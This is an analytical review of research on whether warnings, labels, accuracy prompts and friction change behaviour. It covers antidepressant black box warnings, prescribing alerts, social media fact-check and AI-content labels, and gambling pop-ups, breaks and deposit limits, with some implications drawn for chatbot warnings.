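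Most of the criticism was about Lu and colleagues' use of poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) describes seven critical letters. One came from a group that included two researchers from the study Lu and colleagues had cited to validate the measure. According to Spielmans and colleagues, the group said that the measure picks up only about 40% of suicide attempts and that a third of the poisonings it counts are not attempts. The group also listed five other data sources that showed no increase in attempts or suicides.

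Missing 60% of attempts would not by itself create a false rise if the measure missed the same share before and after the warnings. A bigger concern is that something else changed in those years, such as the number of accidental or recreational overdoses. As a check, Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug. The rise among adolescents shrank to 13.9%, and the rise among young adults, which had been the larger of the two, disappeared. They defend their measure as imperfect but better than hospitals' injury codes, which staff used inconsistently over time, but the check still makes the young-adult result look fragile.

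Lu, Penfold and colleagues (2020) later made a much graver claim in *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, using American death certificates from 1990 to 2017. Suicides among adolescents fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, then rose from 4.4 in 2005 to 7.2 in 2017. They estimate that there would have been 5,958 fewer suicides among adolescents and young adults by 2010 if the earlier decline had continued. Deaths from accidental injuries showed no similar reversal, which somewhat supports their claim.

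The result depends almost entirely on extending the earlier trend. The adolescent rate had been falling by 0.18 a year, and a straight line at that slope reaches about 2.8 by 2010, a third below the 2002 rate, and zero in about 2025. Lu and colleagues stopped their count at 2010 partly because such projections become less reliable with time, but even the projection to 2010 requires the rate to have kept falling considerably.

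Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, used several statistical methods to find when suicide trends changed, rather than assuming they changed when the FDA acted. In their main regression, the decline in suicides reversed in 2007 among adolescents and in 2001 among young adults, years before the warning covered that older group. None of the methods reliably found a change at the time of the warnings, though the data are too noisy to exclude a small effect. They also point out that prescriptions were rising again from about 2007, as were adolescent suicides, which fits poorly with the theory that lack of treatment drives the deaths.

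The 2024 review agrees with Lu, but it isn't independent, because Stephen Soumerai led it and co-wrote both of Lu's studies. The evidence that the warning led to deaths is weak, but there is better evidence that it deterred some people who would have benefited from antidepressants. That evidence comes from adults over 30, whom the dispute mostly overlooks. The FDA never aimed the warning at them, yet antidepressant use among adults aged 30 to 64 also fell well below its expected level. Dawson and Pies reviewed 13 studies that followed individual patients and concluded that antidepressants probably protect adults against suicide.

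Regulators still use boxed warnings. In October 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new one for antidepressant leaflets and said the aim was "not to discourage use". It expects manufacturers to add a card explaining how and when to get help, and a focus group of patients helped finalise the leaflet wording. These additions address a problem with the American warning, which apparently did not get anyone to do the monitoring.

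### Better warnings, and fewer of them

Defenders of disclosure accept many of these failures but deny that they are inevitable. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore the many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Although Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise the psychology of inattention, they conclude that simpler, standardised and more vivid formats can help.

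The obvious fix for medicine bottles is to write "take two tablets in the morning and two in the evening", so that patients don't have to multiply. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* summarises a study in which 82.8% of patients preferred redesigned labels to the existing ones, and about 40% named a table of dosing times as an advantage. These figures measure preference, and people can prefer a label without following it any better.

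There is more behavioural evidence for alerts. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and rebuilt it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and improved their acceptance. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines a rarer and more personal kind of alert, which appeared when a doctor prescribed certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of these 2,361 alerts (63%).

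Acceptance was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so the alerts showed no sign of wearing out over five years, unlike the cigarette labels. They were also infrequent, at about 12 a week in the last year. Doctors accepted 70% of alerts about patients who break down the drug most slowly and 61% of the rest, which suggests some attention to severity. The largest difference was between new and existing treatment. By the study's counts, doctors accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for this type of painkiller and 40% for patients who had one. Many probably reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug was at little risk. Doctors clearly don't override every alert, but the study had no comparison group of ordinary alerts, and genetic warnings may carry unusual authority.

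### Applying this to chatbots

The evidence on medicine labels suggests that a chatbot warning should name an action. Under an answer about a child's paracetamol dose, "Compare this with the strength printed on your bottle" gives a parent something to do in ten seconds, which "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not.

Experience with prescribing alerts suggests showing warnings less often, but it is hard for a chatbot to choose which answers to flag. Prescribing software can check a database of known drug interactions, but a chatbot has no list of its own mistakes. Suppose it gets 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, and an imperfect detector flags 50 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones. One flagged answer in five is then wrong, compared with one in 50 overall, and users see a twentieth as many warnings as they would if every answer carried one. But the other 10 wrong answers carry no warning. Makers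 of medical alerts face the same choice, and they tend to warn too often because a missed danger can be catastrophic. A cruder trigger, such as any question about doses, needs no error detector and would still keep warnings off unrelated answers such as recipes.

In its antidepressant warning, the FDA called for closer monitoring of patients, but prescribing fell and monitoring did not change. Doctors who don't prescribe avoid the weekly time that monitoring takes. A stern warning on a chatbot's medical answers, even if defended as only a request to check them, could have the same result wherever checking is slow or expensive. For example, someone who can't afford a doctor may just stop asking the chatbot.

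## The case for prompts at the moment of decision: social media

Social media is a low-risk place to try out warnings, because someone who decides not to share a Facebook post rarely loses much, whereas a patient who stops asking a chatbot about medicines may go without useful advice. It is also a good place to study warnings, because a platform can show a message just as someone is about to post and then log what that person does.

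Researchers who have tested prompts at the moment of decision argue that timing and relevance matter more than size. A platform-wide health warning, like those New York now requires, doesn't help a user judge a particular story. A small label on a false story, or a question that appears when the user presses "share", reaches the user while they are still deciding what to do.

### Reminding people to think about accuracy

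Most people say it is important to share only accurate news, and they are often good at telling true headlines from false ones when researchers ask them to rate them. But when asked which headlines they would share, people mostly pick the ones that suit their politics, and truth makes little difference. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) attributes much of this gap to inattention. People scroll quickly through news mixed with family photos and cat videos, see how many friends liked each post, and may never consider whether a story is true.

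Their model treats the appeal of sharing a post as a sum. A simplified version with two terms is

*U* = *a*₁*bC* − *a*₂*dF*,

where *C* is how entertaining the post is, *F* is how false it is, and *b* and *d* are how much the person cares about each. The *a* terms are 1 if the person is paying attention to that feature and 0 if not. Suppose that for some false story *bC* is 2 and *dF* is 3 (invented figures). Someone who considers both gets −1 and doesn't share it. Someone who never thinks about accuracy gets 2 and does. A prompt switches *a*₂ from 0 to 1, so it can change the decision without changing what the person values.

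In the most common version of the prompt, participants rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they choose what to share. Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022) pools all 20 experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share false headlines fell from about 34 to 31, while willingness to share true ones stayed at about 40. The gap between true and false headlines widened by 72%, but only from about 5 points to 9. Asking participants how funny a headline was had no such effect.

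These prompts make people less willing to share false items but not true ones, whereas a blunt warning discourages sharing both. But the participants knew they were in a study and only said what they would share. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) report randomised trials that recorded what people actually posted.

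A team at Meta ran the first trial on 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, the team showed half of them reminders to think about accuracy in place of about three ads. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, those who received a reminder were 2.6% less likely to share any in the next hour. They shared about as many other posts as before. The team detected no effect over the whole three weeks.

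Academic researchers studied 75,763 active Twitter (now X) users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites or other questionable content. They aimed to show half of these users about three video reminders a day, rotating 50 videos so that people would not tune them out. That half shared 3.7% less such content than the other half. Only about 60% of them saw any of the videos, and the estimated reduction for those who did was 6.3%. The effect showed no sign of fading during campaigns of one to three weeks. A further experiment on users who had not recently shared low-quality links found no reduction, and the average effect across all four groups is close to zero. Lin and colleagues reasonably argue that a reminder can't stop people from sharing things they weren't going to share.

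So the logged effects are between a quarter and two-thirds of the 10% drop in the surveys. Some of that difference comes from noisy measurement and from users who scrolled past the ads. The ads also appeared at arbitrary points in the feed, so neither trial tested a question at the share button, where the theory predicts the largest effect. Ads that encourage a more lasting change may have no effect. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 28,582 users, in which ads encouraged people who followed inaccurate accounts on X to follow accurate ones. The ads did not change whom people followed.

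### Labelling a particular story

A fact-check label marks a story that someone has examined and found false. Survey evidence is stronger for these labels than for accuracy prompts. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans saw true and false news posts. A randomly chosen group saw labels on most of the false posts. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

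That last result surprised people who had expected labels to backfire among sceptics. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons for it. Sceptics may fear looking foolish if they share something marked as false. They may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to which claims they choose to check. The label may also make them read the headline more carefully. The brief describes the result as a gap between people's attitudes and their "actual behavior", but the experiments recorded only ratings and stated intentions.

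In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed labelled posts to 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users and found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between trusting a post and being willing to share it. The labels lowered trust more than they lowered willingness to share.

There is less evidence from real posts, but it is still favourable. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compared stories that the French news agency AFP checked for Facebook with similar ones that its editors discussed but did not check. One of the researchers worked there as a fact-checker for 18 months. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of false stories on Facebook by about 8%, and people became more than twice as likely to delete their posts. Users whose posts appeared in the checked stories also shared less misinformation later.

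The 8% can't all be attributed to the label, because Facebook also showed posts rated "False" to fewer people, as Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, points out. The deletions are better evidence that users responded to the label, though some may have deleted posts to avoid a penalty from Facebook. Editors also chose which stories to check, and sometimes left a story unchecked because they could find no definitive evidence on it, so the checked and unchecked stories may have differed in ways that affected how they spread.

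A much larger figure comes from Meta's own reports. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide against it when they see that a fact-checker has rated it false. Maldita.es is itself a fact-checking organisation. The figure has no comparison group, so it also counts people who would have backed out at any pop-up or changed their minds anyway.

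In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. The study had a comparison group, and participants could share the statements on their own Facebook pages. Seeing a fact-check cut sharing by about 45%, whether the researchers imposed it or participants chose to read it. Each extra click needed to share a statement also reduced sharing, even though the clicks gave participants no information about whether the statement was true.

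### Interrupting a retweet or a reply

Twitter tried two prompts that worked by interrupting people. In June 2020, it began asking some users who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first (Wagner, 2020, *Read before you RT*). A Consumer Reports reporter saw the prompt when trying to retweet a story about a poll on Covid-19 deaths, and felt shamed into reading the story.

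That September, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. The Next Web noted that the company did not say whether less fake news spread as a result. The announcement is evidence that the prompt achieved its easier aim, getting people to click. But people can open an article without reading it, and even a careful reader may believe a false article.

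In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) report a randomised trial of Twitter's other prompt, which appeared when someone tried to send a reply that Twitter's software classed as offensive. The prompt showed the draft with buttons to send, edit or delete it. The six-week trial covered 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt.

Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. Both groups sent about the same number of replies overall. When the prompt appeared, users sent the reply unchanged 69% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time.

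Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 edited replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, three had become more offensive and 60 were as offensive as before. Many of those 60 had no real change or just an asterisk in a swear word. About 17% of prompts therefore led users to cancel a reply or make it less offensive. The overall fall was smaller, probably because the prompt appeared at most twice a day. Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group triggered it about twice each but sent nearly six offensive replies.

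The trial also shows that people quickly got used to the prompt. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that. But the prompted group also became less likely to write such replies. By the end, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the unprompted group had written at least five replies that qualified for a prompt. Some of the drop in cancellations may therefore have come from people who had already cleaned up their language and were now prompted only on replies they really meant. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and they used the same software to select replies for prompting and to count the offensive ones afterwards. If someone disguised an offensive word with an asterisk and the software missed it, the reply would have counted as a success.

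### What happens to posts without a label

Labelling some false stories can make people more willing to share the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 1,568 social media users an equal mix of true and false headlines. One group saw no labels. Another saw the word "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. The group without labels was willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. The group with labels was willing to share 16.1% of the labelled false headlines and 36.2% of the unlabelled ones.

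Some extra confidence in unlabelled headlines is perfectly rational. If a share *p* of all headlines is true, and fact-checkers correctly label a share *c* of the false ones, then the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

In the experiment, *p* was 0.5 and *c* was 0.75, so an unlabelled headline had a 0.8 chance of being true, and readers were right to trust it more than a coin toss. If fact-checkers reach only 5% of false headlines, that chance falls to 0.51, and the missing label is almost no evidence that the headline is true. The danger on a real platform is that readers overestimate how much has been checked. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 21.5% of participants who answered a question about headlines without a warning thought those headlines had been checked and verified.

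Labels still reduced overall sharing of false headlines in the experiment, from 29.8% to about 21% when stamped and unstamped headlines are averaged. A third group also saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the headlines without a stamp. This eliminated the effect, and the warnings worked as well as before.

In other experiments, including *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, participants who saw flags on misinformation shared less of it but also shared fewer ordinary tweets. Flags can apparently either make unflagged posts look safer or make people warier of all posts, and it isn't clear what determines which effect occurs.

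Wrong labels also do harm. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) put labels on the wrong headlines in three experiments with 1,313 participants, who relied on the labels anyway. Horne and Nevo think people learned this habit from labels that humans write and that are mostly correct, and carry it over to places where labels are less reliable. A label is useful only if people follow it even when they don't already agree with it, so the better a label works, the more harm its mistakes do.

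### Labels on AI-generated content

Platforms and legislators have also turned to labels that identify AI-generated content. These labels indicate where a post came from, but readers have to guess what that implies about its truth.

Labeling persuasive writing as AI-generated seems to have little effect on readers. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92.0% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were, how accurate people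 judged them to be or how willing people were to share them.

Hedrih (2026) explains in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the researchers had corrected errors in the texts and deliberately kept the arguments factual. A sound argument about athletes' pay is equally sound whoever wrote it, so the result doesn't show that people ignored a useful warning. The words "expert AI model" may also have reassured people.

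Other experiments have found that AI labels lower people's opinion of a text without changing much else. In a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a policy made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but did not change support for the policy. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

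Labels have more effect on pictures, perhaps because a photograph is evidence that something happened and an AI-generated image is not. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real posts containing misleading AI images. Every label reduced belief in the post's claims, by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation on average. But the plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post, while labels reading "Manipulated" or "False" made them less likely to say so in the first of the two experiments. This supports the case for labels that name the problem rather than the technology, although the differences were smaller in the second experiment.

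The implied truth effect also seems to occur with pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,354 people, labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. They also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

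The most worrying result comes from an experiment in China by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, published in 2026 and described in ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. In it, 433 people rated posts about food safety and disease. A red label saying that AI had generated the content made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity and data. The false posts matched that image better because they were confident and full of figures, while the true ones had more caveats. Each participant saw only eight posts, on two topics, and did nothing but rate their credibility. This experiment can't establish that AI labels generally make falsehoods more credible, but it is a good reason to test a label on true and false posts separately.

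For a chatbot, a label of this kind would be redundant, because its users already know that a machine wrote the answer.

### What a chatbot could copy

A platform can label a false story because someone has checked it, and one check serves everyone who sees the story. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually with nobody else reading it, and often can't identify which of its sentences is wrong. Comparing its answers with published fact-checks might catch popular myths about vaccines, but not an invented court case or a wrong dose that no fact-checker has seen. The chatbot could instead show cues based on its own uncertainty, but these are estimates, and people used to fact-checkers' labels may trust them too much.

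Labeling only some answers would also change how people read the rest. The detector in the earlier example caught half of the wrong answers, which lowers the error rate among unflagged answers from 2% to about 1% and justifies a little more trust in them. But users who stop checking important answers because no flag appeared could end up worse off. Gemini's old double-check button partly avoided this by marking supported statements as well as doubtful ones, much like the "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps.

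Accuracy prompts would be easy to add to a chatbot because nobody has to identify which items are false. But they rely on what the user already knows. Across 15 of Pennycook and Rand's experiments, the prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible, with a correlation of −0.76 between plausibility and the effect. A fluent answer that gives the wrong dose is plausible to anyone who doesn't know the right one. Someone asking about a dose is also probably thinking about accuracy already, and needs a way to check the answer more than a reminder to think about it.

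Twitter's interruptions look more promising because they depended on things the software could observe. It could detect offensive language from the words of a reply, and human annotators agreed with it on 95% of the replies they checked. The wording of a statement doesn't show whether it is false, but a chatbot can detect whether a user has opened any of the sources it cited, as Twitter could with articles. If a user copies a legal citation without opening the source, the chatbot could ask whether they want to look at it first. It would have to ask sparingly, since Twitter's users were already paying less attention by the second prompt.

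## The case for friction and limits: gambling, screen time and pack sizes

Twitter's prompts required a click and left the decision to users. Researchers who study gambling and phone habits often want stronger measures, because the people they worry about usually already have the relevant information. A warning that slot machines cost money is unlikely to stop someone who meant to play for half an hour and is still playing at midnight.

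The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, explains the problem in terms of "hot" and "cold" states. On a quiet Sunday morning, a gambler in a cold state decides to spend no more than £50 a month. On Saturday night, in a hot state, with his team a goal down and tempting odds on the screen, he pays in another £100. A warning would have to persuade him each time this happens, whereas a limit he had set on Sunday morning would block the payment without having to change his mind.

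Gambling apps also tend to make betting easier than stopping. In one app the Behavioural Insights Team examined, tapping a notification opened the app with the suggested bet already on the customer's slip, while tools for controlling gambling generally took more effort to reach. If such small savings of effort can draw people into a bet, a few extra steps might deter them. The French Facebook experiment on false political statements supports this, since each extra click reduced sharing even though it gave users no information.

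How far to take friction and limits is an old dispute in gambling policy. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, describe two schools. The Reno Model leaves the decision to the gambler and relies on good information and tools that don't intrude on people who gamble without trouble. Supporters of the Public Health Model treat gambling harm as a problem of whole populations and favour rules that apply to everyone, such as mandatory loss limits and breaks in play. They accuse the Reno Model of libertarian ideology and of failing to protect people as gambling spread.

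### A limit that people wanted

The best evidence for limits comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment with 1,933 participants, who installed an app that tracked their phone use. Some also got a function that let them set a daily time limit on each social media app. They usually could not override a limit immediately, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). Using the function was optional and unrewarded, but Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports that 89% of those who had it used it, and that the group as a whole used social media less than the control group throughout. REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction* puts the reduction at 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

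The experiment gave these participants a way to hold themselves to a decision, and they were willing to pay to keep it afterwards, though they had learned nothing new about Instagram. Allcott and colleagues also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media less now makes it easier to use less later.

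People who agree to install a research app may be keener than most to cut down, so 89% is probably more than a phone company could expect. The delay before a limit could be lifted may also have mattered a lot. In several experiments described in Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, people who set themselves a time limit spent longer on a website than people without one. Only very low limits worked, such as 15 seconds of Pinterest in a five-minute task. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. But these tasks lasted minutes, so they are weaker evidence about everyday habits than 12 weeks of real phone use.

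### Pop-ups and forced pauses

Gambling companies interrupt players more often than they limit their gambling. A pop-up might show players how long they have been playing, correct a false belief about luck or prompt them to consider whether they need a break. New Zealand requires such messages on gaming machines at least once every 30 minutes of continuous play.

Bjørseth and colleagues pooled 18 studies of pop-ups shown to gamblers and found a standardised effect on behaviour of 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746), which is usually called moderate. If the measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player who saw a pop-up would have gambled less than a randomly chosen player who didn't see one about 64% of the time. The effects were short-term and varied between studies more than chance would explain. Some studies had no control group and only compared the same people before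 and after a pop-up.

A message that nearly everyone ignores can also have a moderate standardised effect. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, analysed 1.6 million sessions on a real gambling site. The site showed a pop-up to anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. The original pop-up showed the number of games played and offered a choice to continue or stop. A fuller version added that few people play so long, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time and that a break often helps. Of the sessions that reached the pop-up, 0.67% ended there with the original version and about 1.4% with the fuller one.

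Auer and Griffiths convert that difference into a standardised effect of 0.42, close to the pooled figure. They calculate it from the odds of stopping, which roughly doubled. But more than 98 in 100 sessions continued with either wording, and most of the players who stopped ignored the pop-up on at least one other occasion. The two versions also ran in different months, so something besides the wording may have changed.

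*A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* points out that it is often unclear whether a pop-up's message or the pause changes behaviour. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, tried to isolate the message's effect. They invited French online gamblers to a hospital laboratory to play on their favourite site with their own money. Four times, a pop-up stopped play until the gambler closed it. One group saw facts about gambling, a second questions such as "Have you spent more money than you intended?" and a third blank boxes.

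The messages had little effect. Compared with blank boxes, the questions shortened play among people betting on sports and horses, but not among poker players. The facts weakened the illusion of control in gamblers already at some risk of harm, which is a change in belief rather than behaviour. Most participants found the pop-ups irritating. Caillon and colleagues analysed only 58 people, divided by message, type of game and level of risk, so they could easily have missed an effect or found one by chance. Every group was interrupted, so the trial cannot show what the pause itself achieved.

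*The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial of the pause. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, already stopped online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. The researchers randomly assigned some players to longer breaks. Over five weeks, 21,129 players had 156,989 breaks, which they could not get around by opening another session.

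| Length of the forced break | Median extra time before the next bet | A quarter of breaks led to an extra pause of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.5–0.6 minutes | 2.2–3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 8.7–9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5–6.7 minutes | 39.9–45.5 minutes |

Players typically returned within about half a minute of the end of a 90-second break. After a 15-minute break, they typically stayed away for another six or seven minutes, and in a quarter of cases for 40 minutes or more. Hopfgartner and colleagues reasonably conclude that a 15-minute break interrupts a session in a way that a 90-second break does not. Adding a log-out button to the pop-up lengthened the extra time away by 24%, while showing the day's bets and losses had no clear effect on it.

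The length of the break made no difference to how much players bet when they came back. In every group, the typical player bet about 20% less in the hour after a break than in the hour before it. The breaks probably had little to do with that drop, because an hour of unusually heavy betting tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 141 students, longer breaks increased the craving to play, but the Norwegian data show no sign that players made up for lost time with bigger bets. However, the trial had no group without breaks, and its reported results don't show whether people with longer breaks gambled less over the whole five weeks.

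Norwegian players also face monthly loss limits, which seem to have stopped some of them more effectively than any break. The number of breaks per day fell in late April, then jumped on 1 May. Hopfgartner and colleagues attribute this partly to heavy gamblers reaching their limit and having to wait for the new month.

### Few people set a limit

Most gambling companies outside Norway leave it to customers to set limits. A deposit limit caps how much someone can pay into a gambling account in a day, week or month. All the major online operators licensed in Britain offer one, but the menus for choosing a limit often include very large sums. The Behavioural Insights Team suspected that these sums act as anchors, figures that pull people's choices towards them even when they are irrelevant.

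It tested this in 2020 with bet365, one of Britain's largest online gambling companies, by inviting 45,000 customers who had no limit to set one. The standard menu went up to £100,000. A second version stopped at £250, and a third had an empty box in which customers typed their own figure. Customers set limits about 45% lower with the shorter menu and 46% lower with the box. A few very large limits distort these averages, but the medians were also lower, at £8.30 a day with the shorter menu and £7.10 with the box, compared with £14.30 with the standard menu.

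This tiny change had a large effect and took no choice away from anyone, since customers in all three groups could still set a limit of £100,000. But only 1,731 customers, about 4%, set any limit at all. Among them, those who used the empty box deposited an estimated £361 over the next 30 days, compared with £446 for those who used the standard menu. That is 18% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team calculated that detecting an 18% reduction would take about 9,750 people with limits, which at 4% uptake means inviting nearly 250,000 customers.

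### How a large effect becomes a small one

Suppose a share *u* of customers takes up a tool, and the tool changes their spending by an average of *e*. If it has no effect on anyone else, the average change across all customers is

*u* × *e*.

With the bet365 figures, *u* is 0.04 and *e* is about −£85, if we take that uncertain estimate at face value. The average change is therefore about −£3.40 per customer over 30 days. Customers in the standard group deposited an average of £399, so an 18% reduction among users of the tool is a reduction of less than 1% across all customers.

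The trial did not show such a reduction. Across all 43,002 customers with usable data, those offered the empty box deposited £402 on average, £3 more than the standard group. Individual deposits vary so widely that the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about £24 less to £30 more, which is too wide to detect an effect of £3.40. Uptake was similar in all three groups, so the calculation concerns the redesign of the tool. The trial had no group without access to deposit limits, so it cannot show what limits themselves achieve.

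In January 2026, the Behavioural Insights Team reported a trial it ran with Danske Bank on 9,701 customers who had recently lost at least £150 to gambling within about a month. Two groups got a message in the bank's app about its free spending limits and gambling blocks, and a third got no message. About 64% of those who got a message opened it, but fewer than 3% clicked through for more information, and only 57 people in the whole trial (0.6%) newly set a limit or block.

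Gambling deposits were 1.2% lower with one message and 3.0% lower with the other. Neither result was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals include reductions of nearly 10% as well as small increases. Use of the tools can hardly explain a 3% reduction. Even if 0.6% of customers had stopped gambling completely, total deposits would have fallen by only about 0.6%, assuming those customers had been spending an average amount. The reduction is either chance or an effect of the message on people who did not use the tools. Several measures moved in the same direction, which the Behavioural Insights Team finds encouraging, but two of them, deposits and net losses, largely measure the same money.

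### More users do not always mean less gambling

In an earlier trial, the Behavioural Insights Team tried to raise *u* by rewriting an operator's email so that customers needed fewer steps to reach the tools. The share who set deposit limits rose by 1.5 percentage points, or 23%, but customers gambled as much as before.

Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, sent messages about setting limits to customers of four Australian betting sites. Within five days, 0.71% of recipients had set a limit, compared with 0.08% of customers who got no message. The odds were about eight times higher after adjustment for earlier behaviour, but the difference was only about six more limits per 1,000 customers. Messages about other people's good experiences or the customer's own benefit did no better than a plain description of the tool. Customers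 who set limits then cut their betting and losses more than those who did not, but they may have already decided to cut back and might have done so without a limit.

Adding friction to a protective tool, instead of to the gambling itself, can discourage people from using the tool. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a second bet365 trial, in which some customers saw an extra step when setting a limit. To strengthen their commitment, the step asked them either to write advice to someone else setting a limit or to pick their own reason for setting one, and text messages later reminded them of what they had entered. Among 23,592 customers, 4.4% set a limit with the ordinary screen, 3.6% with the advice step and 2.9% with the reason step. Deposits were about the same in all three groups.

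In one trial, prompts led more online gamblers to set deposit limits, but the prompted customers lost about as much over the next 90 days as the others. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) studied 4,328 new customers in Finland who mainly played online slots. Without a prompt, 6.5% set a limit. With one, the share was 21.9% when the prompt came just after the first deposit, 38.8% when it came just before, and 45.0% when it came during registration.

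So *e* depends on who takes up the tool and how strictly it binds them. Customers in this trial could choose any limit, and when they hit it, a message invited them to click to change it, though an increase took seven days to apply. About a third of those who set a limit after a prompt later raised or removed it. Half the customers gambled on three days or fewer, which also left little gambling to prevent, but the prompts made no difference among the most active tenth either.

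Ivanova and colleagues' figures also show that comparing people who set limits with people who don't can mislead. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not, probably because people who already gamble heavily are more likely to look for one. Among customers prompted before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less. Either result alone could suggest that limits change losses, but the randomised comparison found no effect.

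*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviews 55 studies and offers one explanation for the low uptake, which is that many gamblers think the tools are for people who already have a problem rather than for them.

### Defaults

A default applies unless someone changes it, so nobody has to seek it out or admit to a problem. The Behavioural Insights Team asked 2,114 British adults to set a deposit limit in an online experiment. Some started from a default of £50, which they could change. Their limits averaged £62, or £57 if changing the default took an extra step. Limits averaged £80 among people who had to type in a figure without a default, and £77 among those who could leave the box blank.

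The team uses this evidence to recommend default limits for every gambler. The experiment shows that a default changes the number people choose, and about seven in ten of those given a default thought a limit would make them feel more secure. But nobody was gambling with a real account, and the first bet365 trial had already shown that people's limits can be halved without a detectable change in their deposits.

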